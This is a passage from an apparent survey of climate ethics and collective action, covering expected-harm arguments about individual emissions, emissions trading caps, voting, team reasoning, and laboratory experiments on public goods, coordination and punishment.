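Hedden finds a gap in Kagan's claim. Sometimes one outcome is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as another, as people often say of two very different careers. A series of outcomes could then get much worse overall even though no step was worse than the one before. Hedden argues that a reasonable rule for choosing between such outcomes would still forbid most of the acts in question.

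The puzzle matters less for climate change than for pain, because many climate harms have a physical trigger. For example, a river either rises over its flood wall or does not. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defend the Sunday drive in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* They reply that climate change is a property of the whole mass of greenhouse gas, not of its molecules, much as oil is slimy though no single molecule of it is. Chappell (2020), in *Emergence and Incremental Impact*, answers that one more molecule can still decide whether the whole has the property. For instance, 275 water molecules can form an ice crystal, but 274 cannot.

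### From one drive to the weather

Budolfson also objects that one person's restraint would only delay a disaster very slightly. Suppose the disaster follows once the air holds a certain amount of carbon dioxide. If one person stays at home instead of driving 40 kilometres, they avoid emitting about 14 kilograms, but the rest of the world will reach that amount anyway. Since the world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, the delay is about eleven millionths of a second.

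In *Against Denialism* (2019), Broome argued that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. He pointed out that because the atmosphere is chaotic, a tiny disturbance now will within a few decades change where and when typhoons occur, so a single drive will almost certainly cause some deaths and prevent others. To measure the net effect, he used the social cost of carbon, economists' estimate of the damage done by one more tonne of emissions.

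Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, replies that chaos is as likely to make things better as worse, so these effects cancel out. This seems right. Chaos therefore shows that the drive has effects, but not that they are bad on balance, so the expected harm must come from the extra warming.

Nefsky sees a better answer to the problem of timing. If the world one day stops adding carbon dioxide to the air, the final amount will be 14 kilograms higher because of the drive, and no one else will make up the difference. She thinks the final amount is very unlikely to fall just past a dangerous level. But Kagan's arithmetic still applies. Suppose that there is one harmful step for every billion tonnes, which is the amount emitted by about 71 billion such drives. One drive then has a 1 in 71 billion chance of causing a step, so its expected harm is exactly its share of the harm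 that the step does. Nefsky grants that there is some such chance but doubts that it always outweighs the pleasure of driving.

Kabir Bakshi criticised Broome's article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*. Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, raised these objections:

- Broome's reasoning would condemn breathing and exercise, which also release carbon dioxide. The usual reply is that plants recently took this carbon out of the air, so breathing adds nothing overall. Bakshi thinks that Broome cannot give this reply, because for him only expected harm matters. But if breathing adds no carbon overall, it causes no extra warming and hence almost no expected harm.
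- Staying at home also disturbs the weather, so by Broome's reasoning it does expected harm too. This tells against an argument from chaos alone. It does not tell against one from warming, since only the drive adds fossil carbon.
- Broome recommends carbon offsetting, which means paying to remove as much gas as one emits. But removing other molecules later will not undo the storms that the drive rearranged. Here too the answer must be that the rearranged storms are as likely to be milder as worse.
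- The social cost of carbon comes from models that add a large amount of emissions and divide the damage by its size. One well-known model adds a billion tonnes of carbon. Someone who denies that single drives do harm will not accept a figure that assumes every tonne does its share.

The last objection is the most serious, because an average over a billion tonnes need not hold for any particular 14 kilograms. But about 260 billion Sunday drives emit a billion tonnes of carbon. If none of those drives raised the expected harm, all of them together could not either. A driver who thinks his own drive is harmless therefore needs a reason to believe it differs from the others, much as Kagan's customer needed her phone call.

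### How much harm per person

The American philosopher John Nolt estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions, about 1,840 tonnes, cause the death or severe suffering of one or two people. Nye, in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, reports that Avram Hiller used the lower figure to calculate how much of that harm a 40-kilometre drive causes. Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, later tentatively estimated the harm using much more detailed statistical work, counting only the shortening of lives. The last two rows of the table below apply Broome's totals to the same 1,840 tonnes.

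| Estimate | Life lost to an average American's emissions | Life lost to one 40 km drive |
|---|---|---|
| Nolt's lower figure, as Hiller uses it | One life of 80 years | 5.4 hours |
| Broome, if the world responds very weakly | Six or seven years | About 26 minutes |
| Broome, if the world responds moderately strongly | Half a year | About 2 minutes |

Broome's two figures differ more than tenfold, so one person's emissions do far less damage in a world with effective climate policies. Estimating the harm of a drive therefore requires guessing what governments will do.

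The range also affects a dilemma that Nefsky poses. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies often and takes a drive in her SUV most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat, hardly travels, and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. Nefsky stipulates that one of Green's drives emits as much as one of Lavish's and brings as much pleasure. The expected harm is the same, so under the theory either both drives are wrong or both are permissible. Nefsky finds neither result believable. If a drive shortens someone's life by five hours, Green should probably stay at home. If it shortens it by two minutes, both women could argue that the outing is worth it, and the theory would give grounds to criticise Lavish only for how much she does in total. Nefsky concludes that duties to cut emissions must leave people some choice about when and how to fulfil them.

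Some of the disagreement is about whether tiny benefits add up. Budolfson, in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, imagines an asteroid that will destroy the earth. Each person who makes an unpleasant journey to Kansas and fires a ray gun will delay the end by a thousandth of a second. Budolfson thinks it is obvious that nobody has to go for such a trivial gain. Yet a thousandth of a second for each of eight billion people adds up to about 93 days of life. Someone who would spend a week to give one stranger three more months must explain why the same amount of life is worth less when it is split into portions nobody can notice. Climate change is the easier case because some people lose decades of life to it and others lose nothing.

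### When a cap cancels the saving

A person's cut in emissions, whatever its size, can fail to reduce the total because it leads someone else to emit more. Lawford-Smith (2016), in *Difference-Making and Individuals' Climate-Related Obligations*, notes this possibility but thinks it does not apply to most actions. A fixed limit on emissions can make it apply to every action that the limit covers.

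Suppose a government issues 1,000 allowances a year, each permitting one tonne of carbon dioxide. A power station uses 600 and a cement works 400. A household then puts solar panels on its roof, and the power station emits 599 tonnes. The power station sells its spare allowance to the cement works, which emits 401 tonnes, so the total is still 1,000. Economists call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down in one place raises the surface in another. It also cancels some government measures. If one country subsidises wind farms under a limit shared with others, the subsidy may only make allowances cheaper for its neighbours.

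The European Union's emissions trading system, which covers power stations, heavy industry, shipping and flights within Europe, worked much like this until recently. In 2019 the EU began to move part of the surplus of unused allowances into a reserve, and since 2023 it has cancelled allowances in the reserve above a limit. That limit is 400 million under the rules that lawmakers adopted in 2023. What happens to a saved tonne then depends on the size of the surplus:

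- Above 1,096 million allowances, 24% of the surplus goes into the reserve each year. A spare allowance that nobody uses has a 24% chance of going in during the first year and a 56% chance over three years.
- Between 833 and 1,096 million, everything above 833 million goes in. One more spare allowance means one more in the reserve, so the EU cancels the whole tonne.
- Below 833 million, nothing goes in, and somebody can use the allowance later.

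The European Commission put the surplus at about 1.15 billion allowances at the end of 2024, so a tonne saved then was likely to reduce total emissions by a large part of a tonne. The economist Grischa Perino described the change in a 2018 article as a temporary puncture in the waterbed. The effect on total emissions ends when the surplus runs down, and it would also end if lawmakers kept the reserve's allowances instead of cancelling them. The 2023 rules provided for a review in 2026.

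The effect does not apply to everything a person does. The EU system does not cover farming, so it does not cancel the methane saved by eating less beef. It also leaves out driving for now, although a second system for petrol and heating fuel is due to start in 2028. Where there is no cap, a saving is offset only to the extent that lower prices lead other people to buy more, as in Norwood and Lusk's estimates for chicken.

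### The arithmetic of a vote

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that people may go on taking Sunday drives but have a duty to press their governments to act. But if one drive makes no difference, one letter or one vote may make none either. Nefsky notes that a petition or a protest will usually go the same way with or without one ordinary participant. Anyone who rejects private restraint because a single act achieves nothing must therefore reject most political action too, unless small chances of making a difference matter, in which case they matter for the drive too.

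Nye applies the expected-harm method to voting. He imagines an American presidential election in which one candidate would cut the country's emissions to zero by 2050 and the other would leave them unchanged. He assumes that a voter has, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of casting the deciding vote, and that the population is 326 million. Using Nolt's lower estimate, he calculates that a vote for the first candidate saves 5.4 lives on average (326 million ÷ 60 million).

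That result depends on an estimate of harm that may be far too high, but the comparison with private restraint does not. Nye's vote is worth 5.4 American lifetimes of emissions, or about 10,000 tonnes, however much harm each tonne does. The last column in the next table assumes that the winner achieves only 1% of what was promised.

| Voter | Chance of deciding the election | Expected cut | If the winner achieves 1% |
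|---|---|---|---|
| Average American | 1 in 60 million | 10,000 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Wyoming | 1 in 30 billion | 20 tonnes | 0.2 tonnes |

Even with such a weak winner, the average vote is worth about 7,000 Sunday drives. The Wyoming vote is worth only about 14, so the advantage of political action depends heavily on where a person lives. Nye also assumes an unusually good candidate, who removes every citizen's lifetime emissions, including those from before the policy takes effect.

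Budolfson's objection is stronger for voting than for buying chicken, as Hedden accepts, because voters can learn from polls roughly where the threshold lies. If one side has a clear lead, the chance of casting the deciding vote can be far below Nye's average, and only close elections with high stakes escape the objection. Voters can also be wrong about which candidate is better. A voter who is 75% sure, and whose mistake would do as much harm as a correct choice would do good, should halve the expected benefit.

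None of this gives a selfish person a reason to vote, since almost all of the benefit from those 10,000 tonnes goes to other people.

### Asking what we should do

Some theorists think "What difference do I make?" is the wrong question to start from. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed an alternative called team reasoning, in which a person asks what the group should do and then does her part.

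Defenders of team reasoning often explain it with a game called Hi-Lo. Anna and Ben each choose High or Low without talking. They get 2 points each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Nearly everybody thinks that High is obviously right. But standard game theory tells each player only that they should choose High if they expect the other to, so it cannot explain why either should expect it. A team reasoner asks which pair of choices is best for both players, sees that it is High and High, and chooses High.

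On the lake, a team reasoner fishes lightly because 3 each is better for the pair than 2 each. Bacharach's *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006) also allows for uncertainty about whether the other player thinks as a member of the team. If each fisher has an even chance of doing so and otherwise fishes heavily, the plan to fish lightly gives the pair 5 on average, against 4 if neither fishes lightly, so it is still worth following. In the stag hunt, with the same even chance, the plan to hunt stag gives the pair 5 on average, while hunting hare gives them 6. The chance that each hunter is a team reasoner must be above three in four before the plan is worth following, which is how confident an ordinary hunter must be that the other will hunt stag. Team reasoning therefore removes the temptation to free-ride, but not the risk of hunting stag alone.

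For Sugden, whether a person should do their part depends on having some assurance that the others will do theirs. Budolfson similarly holds that refusing to cooperate is free-riding when most people cooperate, but is only refusing to be a sucker when almost nobody else does.

John Roemer, an American economist, reaches a similar conclusion in *How We Cooperate* (2019). In a Nash equilibrium, each person takes the others' choices as given, whereas in what Roemer calls a simple Kantian equilibrium, each person chooses what he would most like everyone to choose. In the earlier model of charity, 99 people have $100 each, and each person's satisfaction is their own spending multiplied by the total given. Acting separately, they give $1 each. Kantians would each give $50, the equal gift that would suit each of them best if everyone gave it, which brings the group to its best total of $4,950. Where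 people differ, Roemer has each person ask whether he would like everyone to raise or lower their contributions in the same proportion, and Roemer proves that the result is efficient under fairly general conditions.

A person who acts as a Kantian alone does badly. If one person gives $50 while the other 98 give $1 each, his satisfaction falls from 9,801 to 7,400 and everyone else's rises from 9,801 to 14,652. Roemer presents his theory as an account of how people cooperate when they trust one another, so it does not explain how they start cooperating.

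Asking what everyone should do can also give absurd answers. Sinnott-Armstrong points out that it would be a disaster if nobody had children, but that does not make it wrong for a particular person to have none. The best plan for a group usually gives different people different things to do. In his example of the unsafe bridge, the best plan is to send engineers and share the bill. For climate change, the best plan may well be a carbon tax or a cap on emissions. Each person's part is then to help bring that policy about, so team reasoning can lead back to institutions.

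### Personal choices that change rules

In *Somebody Should Do Something* (2025), Michael Brownstein, Alex Madva and Daniel Kelly return to the argument of their 2021 essay and call the choice between individual and structural change a false one. Laws, markets and customs shape what people do, but they change only when people act, so structural change depends on individual choices. According to the book, the most powerful personal choices are those that lead people to work with others.

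Calculating expected effects supports much of this. Suppose a teacher would save two tonnes a year by giving up her car. Some parents are also asking the school district to replace its diesel buses, which would save 200 tonnes a year, and her joining them would raise their chance of success from 40% to 45%. Joining would therefore save an expected 10 tonnes a year, five times as much as giving up the car. She can do both, and the two efforts help each other if her neighbours copy her or listen to her more because she cycles.

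That help may be weak. Nefsky thinks that a person's private habits have only a tiny chance of influencing enough people to affect the climate, and she quotes Garrett Cullity's remark that turning off the lights sends no effective political signal, while joining a lobbying movement can. Brownstein, Madva and Kelly can accept this, since they value private choices largely for what they lead to. But a person has limited time and money, so even if she can do both, she still has to decide how to divide them. In the teacher's case, the best division depends on how much a meeting raises the chance of new buses, and on whether giving up the car makes her more or less likely to attend.

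## Laboratory experiments: groups of different sizes left to themselves

How much private effort can achieve depends partly on how people behave when no rule makes them cooperate. To study this, economists put volunteers in groups, explain the payoffs, usually keep them from talking, and pay them according to what everyone chose. Standard theory predicts that self-interested people will give nothing in a public goods game, but it often cannot predict which outcome a group will reach in a coordination game.

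### Public goods with up to a hundred players

Most public goods experiments use groups of four to six people. Participants typically give between 30% and 50% of their money in the first round and less as the game goes on.

Few laboratories can hold a hundred people at once, and paying them is expensive. For *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1994), Isaac, Walker and Williams ran groups of up to 100, mostly by spreading the rounds over several days and rewarding students with extra course credit. They concluded that giving depends on the combination of group size and marginal per-capita return. Weimann and colleagues report that seven of the groups had 40 members and a return of only 0.03, so if everyone had given everything, each would have ended up with 1.2 times their starting money. These groups gave less at first than groups of 40 with much higher returns, and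 their giving fell faster. In the one group that played in a single sitting for cash, contributions fell to about 5% by the fifth round and to nothing by the tenth. Olson would have expected this of a large group, but it was only one group, and its members had little to gain by cooperating.

Weimann and colleagues ran many more large groups, all playing for cash. They linked laboratories in Bonn, Duisburg-Essen, Göttingen and Magdeburg over the internet, and a silent video link showed participants that the other laboratories were real. Each person received 120 cents in each of ten rounds and stayed in the same group throughout. After each round they saw the group's average contribution but not what any other individual had given. The first series involved 2,840 people, with eight groups for each combination in the table. A few people didn't turn up, so some groups of 100 were slightly smaller.

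| Group size | Return on each cent | Payoff if everyone gives everything | Share given, round 1 | Share given, round 10 | Average over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 240 cents | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 144 cents | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 288 cents | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 240 cents | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 480 cents | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

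Weimann and colleagues read Olson as predicting that a large group will provide almost none of a public good if each member gets almost nothing back from his own contribution, and they conclude that this prediction fails. All the large groups gave substantial amounts at first. Groups of 100 whose members got back 0.04 cents on each cent they gave contributed about as much as groups of eight whose members got back six times as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. At the same return, groups of 100 gave slightly more than groups of 60.

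Large groups gave as much as small ones only in that one combination. The groups of eight gave significantly more than the other three kinds of large group. They gave twice as much as the groups of 100 with a return of 0.02, although full cooperation would have doubled everyone's money in both. So a lower return reduces giving, as Olson expected, and for many real goods the return falls as the group grows. The small groups also lacked the advantages Olson had in mind. Weimann and colleagues point out that members of real small groups usually know and talk to one another, whereas their participants were anonymous. The experiment is therefore better evidence about large groups than about whether small ones have an advantage.

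All the groups fell far short of the best outcome. In a full group of 100 with a return of 0.04, average giving of 22.8% earns each member about 202 cents a round, 82 cents more than if nobody gave, out of a possible gain of 360 cents. By the tenth round the gain is only about 28 cents. Weimann and colleagues think this decline fits the explanation by the economists Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter that many people are conditional cooperators, who start out hopeful, learn that others are giving less than they are, and cut back. They can learn this from the group's average alone.

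To explain the differences between groups, Weimann and colleagues calculated the net gain per member from one contribution. In a group of 100 with a return of 0.04, each cent given brings the group 4 cents, a net gain of 3 cents or 0.03 of a cent per member. In a group of 60 with a return of 0.02, the net gain is only 0.003 of a cent per member. They suggest that people give more when this figure is higher because the advantage of cooperating is easier to see. They tested the idea on eight further combinations, which brought the total to 5,160 participants. Groups of 20 with a return of 0.06 and groups of 100 with a return of 0.02, which both have a net gain of 0.01 of a cent per member, gave 12.0% and 13.4%. Across all the combinations, the net gain per member usually predicted giving better than group size or the return did alone. The experiment did not directly measure what participants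 noticed, so the explanation for the pattern is less certain than the pattern itself.

### The same game in Honduran villages

Students in German laboratories may not be typical. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports a public goods game with 2,591 adults in 134 villages in western Honduras. They played in anonymous groups of five for ten rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Each player received 12 lempiras a round. The experimenters doubled whatever the group gave and shared it equally, so a player got back 0.4 lempiras for each lempira they gave. People in the area earn about 50 lempiras a day in cash, and participants took home between 98 and 290.

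Average giving fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, so these villagers were still giving about half their money at the end. The number who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number who gave everything barely changed. The average doesn't show the lasting differences between people. A statistical model sorted players into low givers, who averaged about 4 lempiras, and high givers, who averaged about 9. From one round to the next, a low giver had a 99% chance of staying low and a high giver had a 97% chance of staying high. At those rates, about one high giver in five would become a low giver at least once during the game, and fewer than one low giver in ten would become a high giver.

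Papamichalis and colleagues go further and argue that groups tip towards either high or low giving. A village had an even chance of ending with high giving if about 60% of its players began by giving more than 5.75 lempiras, and a better chance if more of them did. But each village's players played in separate groups of five, never as one group. Giving also tended to rise among players below 5.75 lempiras and fall among those above it, so players moved towards the middle. The evidence for lasting differences between individuals is therefore stronger than the evidence that groups tip.

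Estimates of how much players respond to one another also differ. In one analysis, the other members' giving in the previous round has almost no effect on what a player gives. In another, designed to isolate cause and effect, a player gives about one lempira more for each extra lempira the others gave on average. Papamichalis and colleagues rely on the second estimate, which fits the usual account of conditional cooperators.

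### Pairs succeed and larger groups fail

Group size has a much clearer effect in coordination games. In 1990 experiments by van Huyck and colleagues, groups of 14 to 16 people played the minimum-effort game used to describe the village dyke. Each unit of effort cost a player 10 cents, and everyone earned 20 cents more for each unit increase in the group's lowest effort. Each player earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7, the highest effort allowed, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. In all seven groups, the lowest effort was 1 from the fourth round on.

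In several sessions the experimenters made effort free for a while, and the groups quickly moved to the best outcome. When the cost came back, effort collapsed again despite this earlier success.

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collected results from five studies of similar games. The table shows each group's lowest effort in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 2 to 6 | Lowest effort was 1 |
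|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The table includes only 14 groups of eight or more, but all of them reached the same outcome. The results roughly fit the rule from global games, which for these payoffs predicts low effort in any group larger than a pair and treats a pair as a borderline case.

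Pairs did much better than the rule implies, probably because players who keep the same partner can teach each other. Choosing 7 for a round or two loses a player little and shows the partner that it is safe to do the same. When van Huyck and colleagues gave players a new partner each round, the pairs no longer reached the best outcome. A stag hunt experiment by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton supports this explanation. In the first round, 60% of players with a fixed partner made the risky choice, compared with 30% of players who would meet a new partner each round. In a group of 15, one player's high effort has no visible effect, because the others learn only the lowest effort in the group.

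### Growing a large group from a pair

Weber noticed that firms and communities often coordinate well despite being far larger than the groups that failed in the laboratory. Most of them began small, so he tested groups that grew. Two students played the minimum-effort game for several rounds, and others joined them, nearly always one at a time, until the group had 12 members. Everybody knew the schedule in advance. In nine sessions, the newcomers sat in the room and saw the lowest effort in every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. In three others, they waited in another room and learned nothing about earlier rounds. Weber also ran five sessions in which 12 people played together from the start.

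All five groups that started with 12 people fell to an effort of 1. Among the nine groups whose newcomers knew the history, the lowest effort when the twelfth person joined was 7 in three groups, 5, 4 and 3 in one group each, and 1 in the other three. All three groups with uninformed newcomers had fallen to 1 by the time they reached eight members. The first pairs in these groups had coordinated well, but in each session at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 the first time they played. The old members knew that newcomers had no reason to expect high effort, so they had a reason to lower their own.

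Even with informed growth, only one of the nine groups kept everyone at 7 until the last round. Weber compared the informed groups with those that started at 12, cautiously counting each group as a single observation because its members influenced one another. On that test, a difference as large as the one he found would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. In a later experiment, he let a participant acting as manager decide how fast the group should grow. All four managers expanded too quickly, and effort fell. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 members with a lowest effort of 6 or 7.

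Members of one group came to expect effort to drop by one each time somebody joined, and lowered their own effort in advance. So a shared history can also teach a group to expect decline. Weber adds that his method does not help a large group that is already stuck.

### A bank run with eighty depositors

In the minimum-effort game, one careless person can ruin the result, so larger groups unsurprisingly do worse. A bank run depends instead on the proportion of people who withdraw, so standard theory predicts little difference between ten depositors and a hundred. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2023) tested that prediction in *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*. They linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and compared groups of 10 with groups of 78 to 90, using 1,246 participants in all.

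In each of 50 rounds, every player had one unit in the bank and chose whether to withdraw it or wait. If everyone waited, each received 2, and if everyone withdrew, each received 1. In the safer version, the bank promised 1.33 to anyone who withdrew, and waiting was the better choice unless more than half the group withdrew. In the riskier version it promised 1.54, and waiting was better only if fewer than 30% withdrew.

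| Promise to those who withdraw | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | All 6 waited | All 4 waited |
| 1.54 | 5 waited, 5 ran, 2 alternated | All 8 ran |

The two groups that alternated were following on-screen forecasts of how many people would withdraw. The players knew the forecasts were random. No large group settled into following them.

Large and small groups began the riskier game with similar withdrawal rates, but the rates soon diverged. Between the first and second paid rounds, 18% of the people in large groups switched from waiting to withdrawing, compared with 10% in small groups. Arifovic and colleagues offer two explanations, which their design cannot separate. People may be less sure what a large group will do, and each person has less influence in one. If 40% of a group of ten have withdrawn in the riskier game, one person who switches to waiting brings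 the number down from four to three, which is the tipping point. In a group of 80, eight people would have to switch together.

The boundary between small and large groups is not always ten. Belotti, Campioni and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination failure in experimental banks of different sizes*, ran a similar game in Rome, with banks of five, seven and ten depositors and a tipping point of 35%. About 40% of players withdrew in the first round at every size. Over the whole game, the figure was 50% in banks of five, 83% in banks of seven and 88% in banks of ten. The banks of ten did worse than many of Arifovic and colleagues' groups of ten, possibly because the banks' members changed every round and so had less chance to build trust.

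The bank results don't necessarily contradict those of Weimann and colleagues, whose groups of 100 did about as well as groups of eight, because the two games reward partial cooperation differently. In the public goods game, each cent adds the same amount to the fund whatever the others do, so a group that gives 23% of its money gets 23% of the possible gain. In the riskier bank game, if only 23% of depositors wait, the bank runs out of money and those who waited get nothing. The public goods game also has only one equilibrium, in which nobody gives, and groups of every size drifted towards it. The bank game has two, and group size affected which one a group reached.

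### How avoidable is coordination failure?

Devetag and Ortmann, in *When and Why?*, survey the laboratory evidence and reject the common view that coordination failure is normal. They conclude that it is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule", in the laboratory and outside it. They think that the early experiments happened to combine many conditions that encourage failure, and they list changes that make success more likely:

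- **Payoffs.** Groups do better when the good outcome pays more or the safe choice pays less.
- **Small steps.** When van Huyck and colleagues later gave groups of five and seven a choice of 101 effort levels over more rounds, they tended to creep upwards.
- **Talk.** In one stag hunt where pairs usually failed, letting both players send a message beforehand eliminated the failures.
- **Varied practice.** Groups of eight played 75 stag hunts with slightly different payoffs each time. By the last ten rounds, about 90% of choices were for the stag, even when hare was the less risky choice.

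This is good evidence that failure is not inevitable, but most of it comes from pairs and small groups. Weber notes that coordination remained difficult in large groups even when people could communicate. Arifovic and colleagues' large groups stayed together for 50 rounds and saw the result after each one. According to the survey, both conditions should help, but the groups still ran on the bank whenever it promised 1.54. They all succeeded when the promise fell to 1.33, as Devetag and Ortmann's point about payoffs implies. But depositors cannot lower that promise themselves, so someone else, usually an institution, has to change the terms for everyone.

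Devetag and Ortmann infer their claim about life outside the laboratory from experiments. They reason that laboratory groups succeed when their members can talk, watch one another and try again, and that people outside the laboratory can usually do these things. They acknowledge that experimenters have paid little attention to whether coordination results hold there.

### From a hundred players to millions

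The stakes in these experiments are low. Weimann and colleagues' participants earned about €15 for 90 minutes, and giving everything in a round cost a player at most about €1.18. Giving up a car is a much larger sacrifice. Still, Papamichalis and colleagues cite research in which higher stakes did not raise contributions on average, and their own participants gave about half their money when total payouts were worth two to six days' cash income. Low stakes alone probably do not explain why people give in the laboratory.

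The effect of short horizons is harder to judge. Weimann and colleagues' players knew that the tenth round was the last, which gave them less reason to build trust. Giving fell less among the Honduran players, who did not know when the game would end, but they also played in smaller groups with a higher return. More rounds alone are not enough for a good outcome, since the large banks in the riskier version stayed with the bad outcome for most of their 50 rounds.

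The small number of players matters most when the return depends on group size. If the return stayed at 0.04 in a group of a million, full cooperation would multiply everyone's money by 40,000, which few real goods could do. If full cooperation instead always quadrupled everyone's money, as it does in a group of 100 with a return of 0.04, the return in a group of a million would be 0.000004, and each cent given would bring a net gain of 0.000003 of a cent per member. The equation that best fits Weimann and colleagues' averages predicts that such a group would give about 9% of its money, but it predicts the same 9% when cooperation benefits nobody. Some of that giving may be warm glow and some may be error. Andreoni estimated in 1995 that only about half of first-round giving was deliberate kindness rather than confusion. The smallest net gain per member in the experiment was also about a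 thousand times larger than in this example, so the 9% is little better than a guess.

In coordination games with groups of two to ninety people, larger groups have more trouble reaching the good outcome when it is risky. But most of these experiments put strangers together all at once, whereas most large groups grew from small ones. Weber's growing groups succeeded some of the time, and only when newcomers had watched the game from the start, which newcomers to a nation of millions cannot do.

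## Laboratory experiments: groups given rules, sanctions and thresholds

In an ordinary public goods game, members can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which hurts fellow contributors as much as the free rider. Some experimenters have therefore let members fine one another or sign binding agreements, and others have added a common danger that the group can avert only by reaching a target.

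### Fining free riders

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the common fund paid each member 0.4 tokens. In some rounds, after contributing, players could see what each of the others had given and pay to reduce their earnings. The cheapest fine cost one token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds, and the computer reshuffled others after every round.

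| Average tokens given, out of 20 | All rounds, no fines | All rounds, fines | Last round, no fines | Last round, fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players paid to fine one another, and they fined a member more heavily the further his contribution fell below the group's average. A player who cares only about money would never pay to fine a stranger he is unlikely to meet again. If all players were like this and free riders knew it, the chance to fine would change nothing. In the fixed groups, players who were fined after giving less than everything gave more in the next round in 89% of cases.

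High contributors did most of the fining, even in the last round of sessions where no two people ever met twice. They paid both to provide the public good and to enforce contributions, although they could have left the enforcement to others. Fehr and Gächter attributed this to anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a group member who had given 2 tokens when the rest had given between 14 and 18, and people typically rated their annoyance 6 on a seven-point scale.

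In the first round, groups that could use fines earned about 40% less than groups that could not. Fixed groups with fines earned more than those without from the fourth round, but reshuffled groups did so only from the ninth. In the last round, fixed groups with fines earned about 20% more. Their higher contributions alone would have raised their earnings by about 41% (30.9 tokens each against 21.9), so fines still used up roughly half the gain.

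### Does the gain outlast the cost?

*Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes a later experiment by Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton, who put 207 people in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds. A fine of three tokens cost the punisher one. In the short games, the chance to fine raised contributions by 3.6 tokens a round but lowered earnings by 4.7. In the long games, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3. Members who expect to be fined for free riding seldom need to be, so fines cost the group less over time while the extra contributions continue. Earnings dropped sharply in the fiftieth round, when no future cooperation was at stake.

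Much larger experiments give a less favourable average. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and whether members could chat. They ran each version with and without fines. They scored earnings from 0, if nobody in the group gave anything, to 1, if everybody gave everything.

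| | Share given, no fines | Share given, fines | Earnings score, no fines | Earnings score, fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 73% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Second wave, new versions | 74% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The averages hide large differences between versions. In the second wave, fines cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Whether members could chat was by far the best predictor of whether fines helped, while the size of a fine relative to its cost to the punisher hardly mattered. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets members agree on what they expect of one another and which free riders to fine. They also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to forecast the results, and neither group did appreciably better than guessing the average every time.

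In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, longer games made fines more effective only when members could chat, which seems at odds with the success of Gächter's 50-round groups. Gächter's groups had only three members and played at least 20 more rounds, and either difference might explain the discrepancy. Alsobay and colleagues' players also gave nearly three quarters of their money without fines, far more than Fehr and Gächter's students, so fines had less room to raise contributions.

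### Fining the people who give most

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with fines and ten without. Six of the cities show the range:

| City | Average given without fines, out of 20 | Average given with fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
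| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Letting players fine each other raised giving in 11 cities and had no statistically reliable effect in the other five. The difference came mainly from antisocial punishment, Herrmann and colleagues' term for fining someone who gave as much as the punisher or more. It was most common in Muscat and Athens and rarest in Boston. In some cities players fined generous members as harshly as free riders, so low contributors had little reason to give more.

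Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had fined them, but they could guess that it was the high contributors. Across the whole sample, people who had just been fined handed out more antisocial punishment in the next round. This punishment was also harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the police and courts were weaker. A comparison of sixteen groups of students cannot establish that weak courts cause such behaviour. If they do, communities that most need an informal substitute for the law will find it hardest to create one.

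Taking decisions about sanctions away from group members may reduce antisocial punishment. In a later experiment by Fehr and a co-author on institutions that people choose themselves, such punishment almost disappeared when judges decided the sanctions.

### Letting people choose the rules

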